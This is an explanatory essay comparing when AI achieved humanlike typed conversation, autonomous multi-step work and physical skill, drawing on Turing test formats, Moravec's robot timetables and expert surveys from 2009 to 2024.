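# Why Humanlike Conversation Arrived Before Autonomous Work and Physical Skill

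## The claim, and what it means for a capability to arrive

Since the 1950s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have measured their machines against human abilities, including holding an open-ended written conversation, completing a long piece of work without supervision, and moving about and handling objects with skill. Of these three, conversation came first. In tests, computer programs can now pass for human when they exchange typed messages with strangers. Nobody can yet leave such a program alone with several weeks of work and count on it to finish the work correctly. No robot can move through an unfamiliar kitchen and use what it finds there as a house guest would.

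Many forecasters expected convincing conversation to come late in the development of human-level AI, either after practical competence in the world or together with it. This was reasonable, because conversation can turn to any subject, so a machine that talks like a person would seem to need most of what a person knows. Some roboticists, however, expected physical skill to be difficult. Moravec's paradox, named after Hans Moravec, is the observation that machines match adults at some reasoning tasks more easily than they match infants at perception and movement.

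Physical skill means perceiving, moving and handling objects in places that have not been prepared for the machine. It includes at least locomotion (walking, climbing stairs, getting up after a fall), driving, and handling objects, which roboticists call manipulation. A machine can have one of these abilities without the others, as a self-driving car does, so physical skill has no single arrival date.

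Autonomous work means completing a task of many steps without human correction. Measuring it means accounting for both how long the task is and how often the system succeeds. Researchers therefore use a time horizon, which is the length of task a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is counted in the hours a skilled person would need. The same system has a longer horizon at 50% than at 80%, so a claim that it can do a day's work is incomplete without a success rate.

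### The Turing test and its formats

The usual test of humanlike conversation is based on a game that the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950 in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Turing wanted to replace the question of whether machines can think with a less ambiguous one. In his game, a man and a woman sit out of an interrogator's sight and answer questions in typed text to hide their voices. The interrogator must say which of them is the man. The man tries to cause a mistake and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Researchers now usually run the three-party Turing test, in which the interrogator talks to a person and a machine side by side and tries to pick the person.

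In the two-party form, one interrogator talks to one hidden partner and decides, without that comparison, whether it is a person or a machine. Turing mentioned a game "with the player B omitted", which he likened to an oral examination. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) traces a fuller version to 1952, when Turing suggested that a jury question a single contestant.

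The two forms need different pass marks. In a two-party game, how often a machine is judged human depends partly on how generous the interrogators are, so its score means little without the score of human partners for comparison. A machine judged human 55% of the time has done nearly as well as a person if the interrogators call 60% of real people human, but much worse if they call 90% human.

In the three-party game, the interrogator compares two partners and must choose which one is human, so a general readiness to judge partners human cancels out. The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human, and guessing produces a rate of 50%. A rate well below 50% means that interrogators can identify the machine. A rate well above 50% means that they detect some difference but mistake it for a sign that the machine is human. Temtsin and colleagues prefer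 this form partly because people readily see human traits in things, and a side-by-side choice limits that tendency.

Turing's own criterion instead compared the machine with the man in the original game. Temtsin and colleagues follow the philosopher Jack Copeland's reading, in which the machine passes if interrogators do no better against it than against the man. If men fool the interrogator in 30% of games and a machine does so in 35%, the machine passes on Turing's criterion but falls short of the 50% mark. People often quote a 70% chance of a correct identification after five minutes of questioning as Turing's pass mark, but Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that this figure belongs to his separate prediction about machines around the year 2000.

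Other test conditions vary too. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, interrogators used a split screen, knew that one partner was a machine, and decided after five minutes or, in a replication, fifteen. Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit and excluded computer scientists and philosophers from the machine game because Turing had wanted non-expert interrogators. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a test run in Finland, judges could answer "undecided". The paper therefore reports an identification ratio, which is the number of correct verdicts minus incorrect ones, divided by all verdicts. Chance performance gives a ratio of 0.

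The machine's instructions also matter. Most recent tests give it a persona prompt, which tells it to converse as a particular kind of person. Temtsin and colleagues told theirs to be a student at a New Zealand university who makes small grammatical errors. A persona can make the test easier to pass. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed, but its makers had given it the persona of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Judges may have forgiven mistakes from a boy writing in English that they would not have forgiven from an adult.

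All these formats leave out the body, as Turing intended. He wanted a fairly sharp line between physical and intellectual capacities, so his players may boast of their strength, "but the interrogator cannot demand practical demonstrations." The organisers of the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, came to think this too lenient, because chatbots had made progress in the game without showing any capacity for thought. The silver medal was for convincing half of a jury by text, but the organisers reserved the gold for a version of the Total Turing Test, which requires a robot body. Machines have been acquiring these capabilities in the same order, with text conversation first.

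### Language models, agents and robot policies

The programs that now do well in these games are language models. A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next (strictly, to every "token", a word or a piece of one). To write, it picks a likely word, adds it to the text, and repeats. Its skill comes from training on enormous quantities of human writing, during which an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the program to improve its predictions. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* describes this as learning the statistical patterns of language in order to predict the next word. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and hold a dialogue.

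Prediction of this kind produces text that sounds right, which is most of what conversation requires, but work requires more. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) recalls first using the chatbot ChatGPT while adapting a compiler to a new Apple chip. It gave him detailed instructions, with names of library calls that looked just like Apple's real ones. The answer was fine as conversation, but his computer reported that the calls did not exist. Brooks adds that coding assistants have improved a great deal since.

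Errors can even help a machine in a Turing test, but an employer who wants a sum done has no use for them. In Turing's sample dialogue, a player takes thirty seconds over an addition and gets it wrong by a hundred. Turing expected a well-programmed machine to make such mistakes on purpose. Ben Bergen, one of the researchers in the San Diego experiments, told UC San Diego that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

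An agent is a language model run in a loop. A program finds commands in the model's output (search the web, open this file, run this code), carries them out, and adds the results to the model's next input. This repeats until the output contains a signal that the job is done. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, many agents also keep notes in files as memory. An agent repairing a faulty program might open the code, change a line, run the tests, receive an error message and change another line, over dozens or hundreds of steps with nobody watching.

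The difficulty comes from the number of steps. If each step goes right 99% of the time and mistakes are never caught, ten steps all go right about 90% of the time, and a hundred steps about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Real agents can do better, because a failed test or an error message lets them go back. But a model that rarely errs in any one reply may still be unreliable over a long job.

A robot control policy is the corresponding software for a body. It turns the current inputs (camera images, joint angles, sometimes an instruction in words) into the next motor command, often many times a second. Engineers may write the policy by hand, or a learning program may derive it from recordings of people steering the robot or from practice in simulation. Each command changes the scene for the next one, and some mistakes, such as dropping a glass, can't be undone. Judging a robot also requires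 knowing whether a policy was controlling it. In tele-operation, a person steers the robot from a distance, so a successful task is evidence about the robot's motors and hands, but not about its perception or judgement, which the person supplied.

### Three senses of "arrive"

A capability can arrive as a demonstration, when someone shows a machine doing a task under stated conditions, perhaps once. It can arrive as reliable human-level performance, when the machine does the task about as well and as often as a competent person across the situations such a person meets. Or it can arrive in ordinary use, when people outside the laboratory depend on it. Brooks draws a similar distinction in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He allows ten to twenty years for a research idea to become a solid laboratory demonstration, typically twenty or more for software to spread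 widely, longer for hardware, and over fifty years of large-scale use before a technology reshapes an economy. Hype moves faster than any of these. The intervals are rules of thumb from cases he chose, but the stages remain distinct even if the intervals shrink, and he thinks bad predictions often come from jumping between the scales.

Brooks uses driving as his example. In 1987 he sat through a talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway outside Munich. In 2012 he rode in a Google prototype on a California highway, and in 2026 he took a driverless taxi in San Francisco from Google's sister company Waymo, which had a licence there for about 4,000 vehicles, a tiny fraction of the city's cars. Driving was demonstrated decades before open-ended conversation, but conversation is ahead in ordinary use. A great many people already use chatbots to write e-mails and look for ideas, while most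 car journeys still have a human driver.

Conversation also had an early demonstration under narrow conditions. In 1972 researchers showed physicians interview transcripts and asked whether the patient was a person or Parry, a program that imitated a paranoid patient. The physicians found it hard to tell, as Temtsin and colleagues recount. If Parry counts, conversation arrived fifteen years before the car near Munich.

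When autonomous work arrived depends on the length of task required. The second International AI Safety Report, quoted in an extract in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), estimated that in early 2026 agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. If reliably completing a ten-minute task is enough, agents arrived at about the same time as the first passes in controlled three-party tests. If the task has to last a week, conversation clearly came first. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because a five-minute chat is itself a short task, and nobody has required a machine to pass as a colleague over a month of correspondence before accepting that it can converse.

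Robots that handle objects show that the three senses don't come in a fixed order. Rethink Robotics, which Brooks founded, delivered thousands of robots with humanlike arms to factories between 2012 and 2018, years before a language model first passed a controlled three-party test. One in an Oregon factory had 35,236 hours on its clock when it shut down in late 2025. These robots were in ordinary use without ever approaching the general dexterity of a human hand, because a factory can arrange the work to suit the robot.

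The claim that conversation came first is therefore weak for demonstrations and for use in prepared places. It is strongest for reliable performance in conditions that nobody has arranged for the machine, which is the sense that matters most to someone deciding what a machine can take over. Headlines tend to blur the distinction between these senses. In Econlib's interview *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence*, the roboticist described a story announcing that driverless cars had reached Tokyo. The story was about one taxi making four round trips a day on a single route, with a person in the driver's seat. Terms also change meaning. "Self-driving car" once meant a car that a family could own and send anywhere, and Brooks observes that it now means a taxi service.

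### What each kind of evidence can show

Dated forecasts by individuals show what those people expected and, when they gave reasons, why. They cannot show what the field believed, because people remember the bold forecasts. Surveys of experts and forecasting platforms come closer to typical opinion, but their results depend heavily on how the question defines success. One respondent may take "passing the Turing test" to mean five minutes with a stranger, while another takes it to mean hours with an expert.

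Controlled Turing tests measure whether particular interrogators can tell a particular model from a person in a set time. They provide good evidence about humanlike text but almost no evidence about work. Benchmarks of long computer tasks measure both how long a task a system can complete and how reliably it does so, but they mostly use jobs whose results a program or an expert can check, so they leave out much office work. Success on a hard task also does not always mean success on easier ones. The Safety Report, in the same extract on *AI Safety*, calls the performance of leading systems "jagged" because they still fail at some seemingly simple things.

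The evidence on robots is the most uneven. A trial with a stated number of attempts gives a success rate for that setting. Deployment figures show that somebody finds the machine worth using, but they may leave out the people who step in when it gets stuck. A video shows that a robot did something at least once, possibly after many failures or with a person at the controls. Brooks (2025) gave his talk *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale* the subtitle "Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient".

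## What individual forecasters wrote, from Turing to Kurzweil

A forecast of when machines will converse is relevant to the order in which capabilities arrive only if its author also predicted when machines would do practical work or handle objects. Turing gave a date for conversation but none for physical skills. Hans Moravec, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, gave dates for robots and ranked social interaction among the last things machines would master. Their forecasts differed because they disagreed about how much of the human mind conversation uses.

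### Turing's fifty years

In 1950, Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of correctly telling a computer from a person after five minutes of questioning. He thought the computers would need to store about a billion binary digits (ones and zeros). People often mistake the 70% figure for a pass mark.

Turing based his figure of a billion binary digits on the brain's storage capacity. Estimates of that capacity ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, and he favored the low end. He believed that the higher kinds of thinking used only a very small fraction of it and that most of the rest held visual impressions. He therefore thought a billion digits should be enough, "at any rate against a blind man", since a sighted rival could draw on a lifetime of seeing even in a typed exchange. He put the eleventh edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica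 at two billion digits. The Manchester computer, on which he ran programs, held about 165,000, so storage had to grow about six thousandfold. He was not worried about speed, because the computer parts that corresponded to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than the cells.

That left the programming, which Turing called the main problem. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and reckoned that at that pace sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if none of their work had to be thrown away. That comes to about 1.1 billion digits, assuming they worked every day of the year.

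Turing hoped it would be quicker to write a program resembling a child's mind and then educate it. Such a machine would have no legs, so nobody could ask it to fill the coal scuttle, and it might have no eyes. He thought neither was much cause for concern, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown that education can take place as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. This is an early argument against what is now called the embodiment claim, which holds that a system cannot master human language without a body acting in the world.

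Turing was less sure about a machine's need for senses than about its need for legs. At the end of the paper he asked which intellectual fields machines should start with. Many people favoured a very abstract activity such as chess. Another option was to give the machine the best sense organs that money could buy and teach it to understand and speak English by pointing at things and naming them, as people do with a child. Turing did not know which was right and thought researchers should try both.

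Computers had the storage Turing asked for ahead of his date. According to Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the supercomputers of 1990 held about a billion bytes, eight times what Turing had specified. Programs first passed controlled three-party tests about twenty-five years after his date, though at a stricter threshold of 50% than he had set. Turing therefore misjudged how hard the programming was, but his forecast doesn't support the view that forecasters expected conversation to come last. He gave no date for a machine that could fetch coal, and his reasoning didn't require one to exist before a machine could converse.

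### Moravec's timetable for robots

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated the computing capacity of the human brain, collected figures for how much computing a dollar had bought at different times, and extended the trend until it reached the brain's capacity. According to Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026), he projected that this would happen in 2028.

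In *The Universal Robot*, published three years after the book, Moravec (1991) set out what he expected along the way. He began by recalling that by 1965 researchers had programs that proved theorems, solved calculus problems and played good checkers. In the early 1970s, groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs worked about as well and as fast as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. This difference shocked his field, and it remained when he wrote. Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if somebody typed in the moves, but roboticists could offer only a complex and unreliable machine for finding and moving the pieces.

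By Hans Moravec's rough estimate, an average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess and proving theorems, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving through the real world. He attributed this pattern to the very long time that evolution had spent on seeing and moving.

Moravec's argument about robots also applies to conversation, because he counted common-sense knowledge among the things computers were a million times worse at. A machine without that knowledge could not get through five minutes of talk with a stranger who was free to choose the subject. A medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. Programmers could not simply add the missing facts, since each new fact could interact with all the others and the combinations would overwhelm the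 computer. Researchers on the Cyc project in Austin, Texas, were trying anyway, and expected to need more than a hundred million logical sentences about everyday objects and actions.

He proposed instead to copy the order in which animals evolved, building machines that moved and saw before machines that thought. He expected this to produce four generations of general-purpose robots.

| Period | What the robots could newly do | Moravec's comparison |
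|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | Get about, find and handle most objects, follow fixed programs | Reptile |
| 2010–2020 | Learn from success and failure | Small mammal |
| 2020–2030 | Simulate their surroundings and rehearse a task in advance | Monkey |
| 2030–2040 | Reason about the simulated world | Most of the abilities of a human being |

His running example was a robot cooking beef Stroganoff. The first-generation robot would have the "personality of a washing machine". If it banged its elbow while chopping the beef, the owner would have to move it or ask the manufacturer for a fix. In the second generation, each step of the program would have weighted alternatives, such as chopping with the right hand or the left. After a collision, "pain" programs would lower the weights of the robot's most recent actions, and after a success, "pleasure" programs would raise them. A robot that repeatedly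 banged its elbow would therefore learn to use its other hand. The third-generation robot would make these mistakes in a simulated kitchen and then cook correctly on its first real attempt.

The last step in Moravec's timetable was to combine reasoning with a competent body. He expected ordinary AI research to be perfecting reasoning programs all along, making them "quite superhuman" by the 2030s. But these programs worked from small amounts of clean information that people had prepared, and a camera's output was far too bulky and noisy for them. A robot with a good simulator would keep tidy records of its world that a reasoning program could use, such as the fact that a knife was on the countertop.

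None of the four generations depends on conversation. Words serve mainly as training signals, when an owner says "good" or "bad" to a second-generation machine. The 1991 paper therefore only partly supports the claim of a reversal. In it, a leading roboticist expects useful household robots by 2010, a generation before any machine has most human abilities. But the paper gives no year for open-ended talk, and its remarks on common sense only imply that talk would come late.

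Although Moravec's paradox is named for his observation that physical skill is hard for machines, Moravec was too optimistic about when they would acquire it. He thought the first generation of robots needed a computer doing a billion operations a second. By his account in 1998, the power available to a single AI or robotics program had reached 500 MIPS (million instructions per second) and was doubling every year, so a billion a second was due around 1999. Computers reached that speed on schedule, but the predicted robot, which could clean a bathroom and cook a gourmet meal from fresh ingredients, had not arrived by 2010, and no robot today can do as much in a kitchen it has never seen.

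### The landscape and the brain estimate

In 1998 Moravec described human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and "locomotion", "hand-eye coordination" and "social interaction" on the mountain peaks. He compared computing power to a rising flood. It had begun to cover the lowlands half a century earlier, driving out human calculators and record clerks, and had reached the foothills by the time he wrote. At that rate, he wrote, it would cover the peaks within another half century.

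This is his clearest statement of the order that events have since contradicted. He put dealing with other people at the same height as walking and handling things, and he said that when the highest peaks went under, machines would be able to interact as intelligently as any human on any subject. Conversation of that quality would therefore arrive at the end, together with physical skill.

He got most of the picture right. Arithmetic, then chess and theorem proving, did go first, and machines still have not matched human manual skill. He misplaced social interaction, though even that error depends on what he meant by the term. If he meant dealing with people face to face, with their expressions, gestures and timing, then that is much harder than a five-minute typed chat, and machines have not yet mastered it. His phrase about interacting on any subject sounds closer to an unlimited Turing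 test, which is also harder than the tests machines have passed. Still, he did not mark typed conversation as a separate, easier skill, and a reader in 1998 would have had no reason to expect it decades before a robot that could tidy a room.

The dates rested on an estimate of how much computing a brain does. Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it unusually well and robot researchers had written programs that did a similar job. About a million nerve fibres run from the retina to the brain, and each signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. The retina seems to process about ten images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement, so it would need 100 million instructions for a million detections. Doing this ten times a second takes a billion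 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.

He then scaled this up by volume. He took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, and multiplied 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 to get 100 million MIPS. The multiplier is uncertain. In 1991 he had used the same figure for the retina but ten trillion operations a second for the whole brain, which implies a multiplier of 10,000. The dimensions he gives for the retina (less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick) imply that the brain is at least 30,000 times as large.

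Moravec checked his estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer used about 16,000 instructions on each position, so Deep Blue's chess performance was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for a whole brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to such a strange task. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so the comparison adds little support for his estimate.

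Moravec's last step concerned cost. Supercomputers in 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, and he expected their successors a decade later to have more than enough power to match a brain. But he did not think anyone would use them for that, because it made no sense to tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to make one artificial person when millions of real people were available for far less. He thought machines with human abilities would make economic sense when their computers cost about $1,000, and he expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

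Forecasts based on the brain's total computing power give a single date for everything a brain does, so they reveal little about which abilities will arrive first. Under this method, conversation could come earlier only if it needed less computing than the whole brain provides. Turing had assumed that it did, since he thought most of the brain's storage held visual impressions and the imitation game needed only a small part of it. Moravec made a similar assumption for chess, accepting that Deep Blue could match Kasparov with a thirtieth of the brain's computing power. He did not do the same for conversation, because he believed that what people say depends on a great deal of mental work they do not notice.

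He also described a way to train robots that is close to how companies now build language models. Big computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as anything a robot could carry, would work through large sets of training examples, and the makers would copy the results into many cheaper machines. Each copy would be "born" fully educated. He did not conclude that this method might suit some peaks better than others, although the examples for language already existed in writing and the examples for chopping beef did not.

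### The objections of 1998

The journal that published the 1998 paper also printed readers' comments and Moravec's replies. Two of the objections are relevant to whether his method could have predicted an order at all.

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pointed out that Moravec's evidence came from chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had long avoided these subjects, Hanson wrote, because they thought progress there depended on computer speed. They had instead chosen problems they believed depended on how much a program knew, and they blamed slow progress on the quantity of knowledge still to encode. If they were right, a chart of computer prices could not show when those problems would be solved, and they probably include understanding ordinary language.

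Moravec answered that Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and John McCarthy, three founders of AI, and their followers had made a giant mistake in hoping to reach full intelligence by "skimming off the conscious surface of human thought". He argued that most human cleverness was unconscious, and that reproducing it would take trillions of operations a second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. He expected robots that evolved from the bottom up to supply the foundation. Hanson asked whether the link between hardware and progress also held for collecting all that knowledge. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly got enormous computers, but he maintained that under current circumstances computer power determined the rate of progress.

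Moravec backed this up with a toy model. It assumes that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, that researchers start with computers of 100 MIPS, and that the cost of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with standard machines would reach human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers, each with a supercomputer costing $10 million a year, would have enough computing power by year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. The model includes the number of researchers, their cost and the price of computing, but it doesn't distinguish between kinds of ability, so walking, talking and planning all arrive in the same year.

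Moravec also gave Hanson a commercial reason for developing AI through robots. The makers of a computer program can leave the hard parts, such as getting information out of the physical world or acting on the results, to the person using it, but a robot's makers cannot. He therefore expected a robot industry, which he thought would grow much bigger than the information industry of the 1990s, to pay for solving the hard parts step by step. The chatbot turned out to be a very successful program that leaves hard parts to its user, who supplies the question, notices if the answer is absurd, and does whatever has to happen in the world afterwards.

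Anders Sandberg objected, in the same commentary, that the retina is a highly optimised, flat structure, while the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that may do far more computing for its size. He offered two other estimates. The first used the number of neurons. The brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, which by Moravec's method gives between 1 and 10 million MIPS. (Sandberg wrote that this made Moravec's figure too small, but the arithmetic makes it too large.) The second assumed that the cortex has 100 million small columns of cells, each linked to about 1% of the others. That makes 10¹⁴ links, and at 100 signals a second on each link and one instruction for each signal, it comes to 10 billion MIPS.

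Moravec argued that volume was a better measure than neuron count, because evolution could as easily have built two small neurons as one large one. He acknowledged that his total would be too high if the retina does more computation per unit of volume than the rest of the brain, and too low if it does less.

The two ends of Sandberg's range differ by a factor of ten thousand. Computing power grows so fast that this shifts the forecast by only about thirteen years if power doubles every year, or about twenty-seven if it doubles every two years. A forecast of human-level hardware can therefore be off by that factor and still be right to within a few decades. But the uncertainty is too wide to support a claim that one ability will arrive ten years before another. Hanson's objection is a more serious problem for the idea that abilities arrive as hardware passes their level, because it gives a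 reason why two abilities that need equal computing power could arrive decades apart.

### Kurzweil's date and the question of a body

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil brought forecasts based on the falling price of computing to far more readers than Moravec had. His best-known forecast is that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. Like Turing's, this forecast is about conversation, and it doesn't by itself indicate whether capable robots should come earlier or later. Machines passed short versions of the test a few years before 2029, which can count in his favour as a forecaster of conversation.

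Moravec's record is harder to judge, because people now read his bottom-up argument in two ways. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), a list of interview questions drafted largely with a language model, asks whether the success of language models has invalidated what it calls his "core thesis", that human-level intelligence needs a physical body. It later asks whether he thought a body was necessary or only that robotics was the practical route to intelligence.

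Moravec's own words in 1991 favour the practical reading, in which robotics is a promising research strategy. Researchers who imitated nervous systems had to examine working brains in detail, which was very slow. The AI programmers had imitated some rational thought, but this seemed to be "only about one millionth of the problem". He felt that robotics would make the fastest progress on the hardest problems, which leaves the other routes open. In his reply to Hanson he went further and called the foundation that robots would provide "necessary". Neither passage makes the strict embodiment claim that a machine without a body could never learn to use language.

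*30 Questions for Hans Moravec* also asks whether text models that write code and solve exams, while robots struggle with ordinary physical tasks, are exactly Moravec's paradox or a violation of what he expected. Judged by his 1998 landscape, they are some of each. Exams and programming belong with theorem proving in the foothills, and the struggling robots are on the peak where he put them, but a machine that can chat about anything violates his expectations. Another question suggests that he might have missed this because he underestimated how far writing, images and video from the internet could stand in for the physical experience of growing up.

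For a profile that New York magazine published in July 2026, a journalist asked Moravec whether his 1988 prediction of when machines would match people still held. According to Infobae, he replied that things were going well, more or less, and would not take so long. Accounts of the predicted date differ slightly. Infobae gives 2028, while the list of questions gives the 2030s for the hardware and roughly 2040 for human-level AI. None of those years has passed, so he may still be right about the date. He spends time talking with ChatGPT, which he calls his artificial friend, about nuclear power, spaceships and AI.

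## Expert surveys, task ratings and forecasting platforms

Learning whether other researchers shared Turing's or Moravec's expectations requires asking the same group when machines will achieve both conversation and physical skill. The two best-known sets of surveys each cover only one of the two. Researchers surveyed in 2009 predicted when a machine would pass the Turing test, but the survey included no physical milestone. In a series that began in 2016, respondents have predicted when machines will be able to do tasks such as folding laundry and wiring a house, but the listed task closest to open-ended conversation is telephone banking.

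### Dating the Turing test in 2009

In March 2009, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel surveyed 21 people at a Washington conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can take on the same range of problems as a person (*How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, 2010). Eleven worked in universities, six of them as doctoral students. The others included three lead researchers at independent AI organisations and a software patent attorney. All but four of the 21 said they were actively doing AI research. The respondents gave dates for four AI milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil (a child of eight or nine), doing Nobel-quality science, and going beyond human level.

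AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI, reports in its summary *AGI-09 Survey* that the median respondent gave machines a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Machines first passed controlled three-party tests around 2025, about fifteen years before the 50% date but well inside the range. The respondents may have had a harder test in mind than the San Diego tests, which lasted fifteen minutes at most. When some of them asked which version the question meant, the researchers told them to think of an hour's conversation, because a chatbot might get through five minutes by tricks.

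The respondents agreed that superhuman AI would not come before the other milestones, but on little else about the order. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the journal version of the study, reported strong disagreement about the order. Two accounts of the published chart from the time give an idea of how close together the milestones were. The blogger int4um (2010) read it as showing that 42% of respondents expected AI to pass a Turing test in ten to twenty years and 38% expected third-grade ability in the same period, a difference of about one person in a group of 21. *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, a post by destinyland on the news site Slashdot, counted seven respondents who expected Nobel-quality work within twenty years.

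Some respondents explained why they expected conversation to come late. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine would have to "skillfully hide such mental superiorities" to pass. Another thought both needed the same kinds of intelligence, but that the test also required a machine to fake human irrationality, imperfection and emotion. Both assumed that researchers would first build a machine that reasons well and then teach it to act human. One respondent added that human habits such as boredom and a wandering mind would get in the way of good science. Goertzel and colleagues saw no compelling reason to spend money on imitating these habits.

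Developers built language models the other way round, starting from human writing with all its quirks, so a few words in a persona prompt were enough to make them fake human imperfection. The argument that imitation is a difficult addition to intelligence failed because of how the models were built, which nobody at the conference could easily have known.

Another respondent, who guessed better, expected the third-grade milestone to come early because progress in language processing might let a machine pass a third-grade exam without being as intelligent as a third-grade child. A machine can likewise pass a short Turing test without having the wider abilities that the test was supposed to indicate.

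A few of the survey's respondents strongly favoured robotics as the path to AGI, while the rest thought it was probably unnecessary. One respondent predicted that within thirty years computers would probably be able to do virtually all the intellectual work of trained people for pennies an hour, and that AGI would also make capable robots cheaper. This prediction put intellectual work before physical skill, which is closer to what has happened than the timetable Moravec published in 1991.

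Still, these were 21 people at a conference for enthusiasts, and AI Impacts warns that they were probably more optimistic than other researchers. Goertzel and colleagues mention a 2006 poll of academic AI researchers, most of whom did not work on AGI. In that poll, 41% said it would take more than fifty years for computers to be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would never happen.

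### Machine-learning researchers, 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts has run a much larger survey four times. For the 2016 wave, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017) contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied. The later waves repeat most of the questions. For the 2023 wave, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024) surveyed people who had published at six venues, and 2,778 responded. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the latest wave, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

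The main question is when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, which the researchers define as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller group instead estimates when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups are supposed to consider whether this is feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

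| Wave | Respondents | 50% chance: every task | 50% chance: every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates for the last wave come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts first published the 2022 survey's date for every task as 2059, and Grace and colleagues later corrected it slightly.

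Neither column gives an order of milestones, so the order has to come from the questions about single tasks, of which there were 32 in 2016 and 39 in 2023. In 2016 the respondents gave even odds that machines would match skilled people at translation by 2024, high-school essays by 2026, truck driving by 2027 and retail work by 2031. They gave the same odds for writing a bestselling book by 2049 and for surgery by 2053. Translation and essays come first among these tasks, and the one distant language task, the bestselling book, is a rare achievement for people too.

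The 2023 respondents, who answered after a year of ChatGPT and GPT-4, put most tasks within ten years. Folding laundry was among them, as were writing a song that could pass for a new one by Taylor Swift and building a payment website from scratch. Grace and colleagues write that all but four of the 39 tasks had at least an even chance in that time, and then list six that did not:

- Working out the equations that govern a virtual world, 12 years.
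- Replicating a high-quality machine-learning paper, 12 years.
- Installing the electrical wiring in a new home, 17 years.
- Researching and writing such a paper, 19 years.
- Proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, 22 years.
- Solving long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, 27 years.

Wiring a house is the only physical job on this list, and three kinds of research come after it. Moravec would have expected the research to come first. An electrician has to crawl through a half-built house, feel for a cable behind a panel and work around the carpenter's mistakes, and in his account evolution spent far longer on such abilities than on mathematics.

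The questions about occupations gave a similar result. In 2016, whether they had studied in Europe, North America or Asia, respondents expected AI research to be the last of four jobs to be automated, with estimates of 80 to 124 years, compared with 31 to 46 years for surgery. In 2023, some respondents named an occupation they thought would be among the last that machines could take over. Computing and mathematics got the most mentions (91), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49) and the arts, sport and media (39). No manual trade made the top five. The respondents were computer scientists, so many of them were naming their own field as among the last to be automated.

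Respondents from different regions disagreed far more about when machines would master tasks than about the order in which they would do so. In the 2016 survey, respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to be able to do every task in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. All three regional groups put driving a truck and selling in a shop well before surgery, and surgery before AI research. The only difference in order was that Asian respondents put selling in a shop slightly before driving a truck, at 10.0 and 10.2 years away.

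### Forecasts against outcomes

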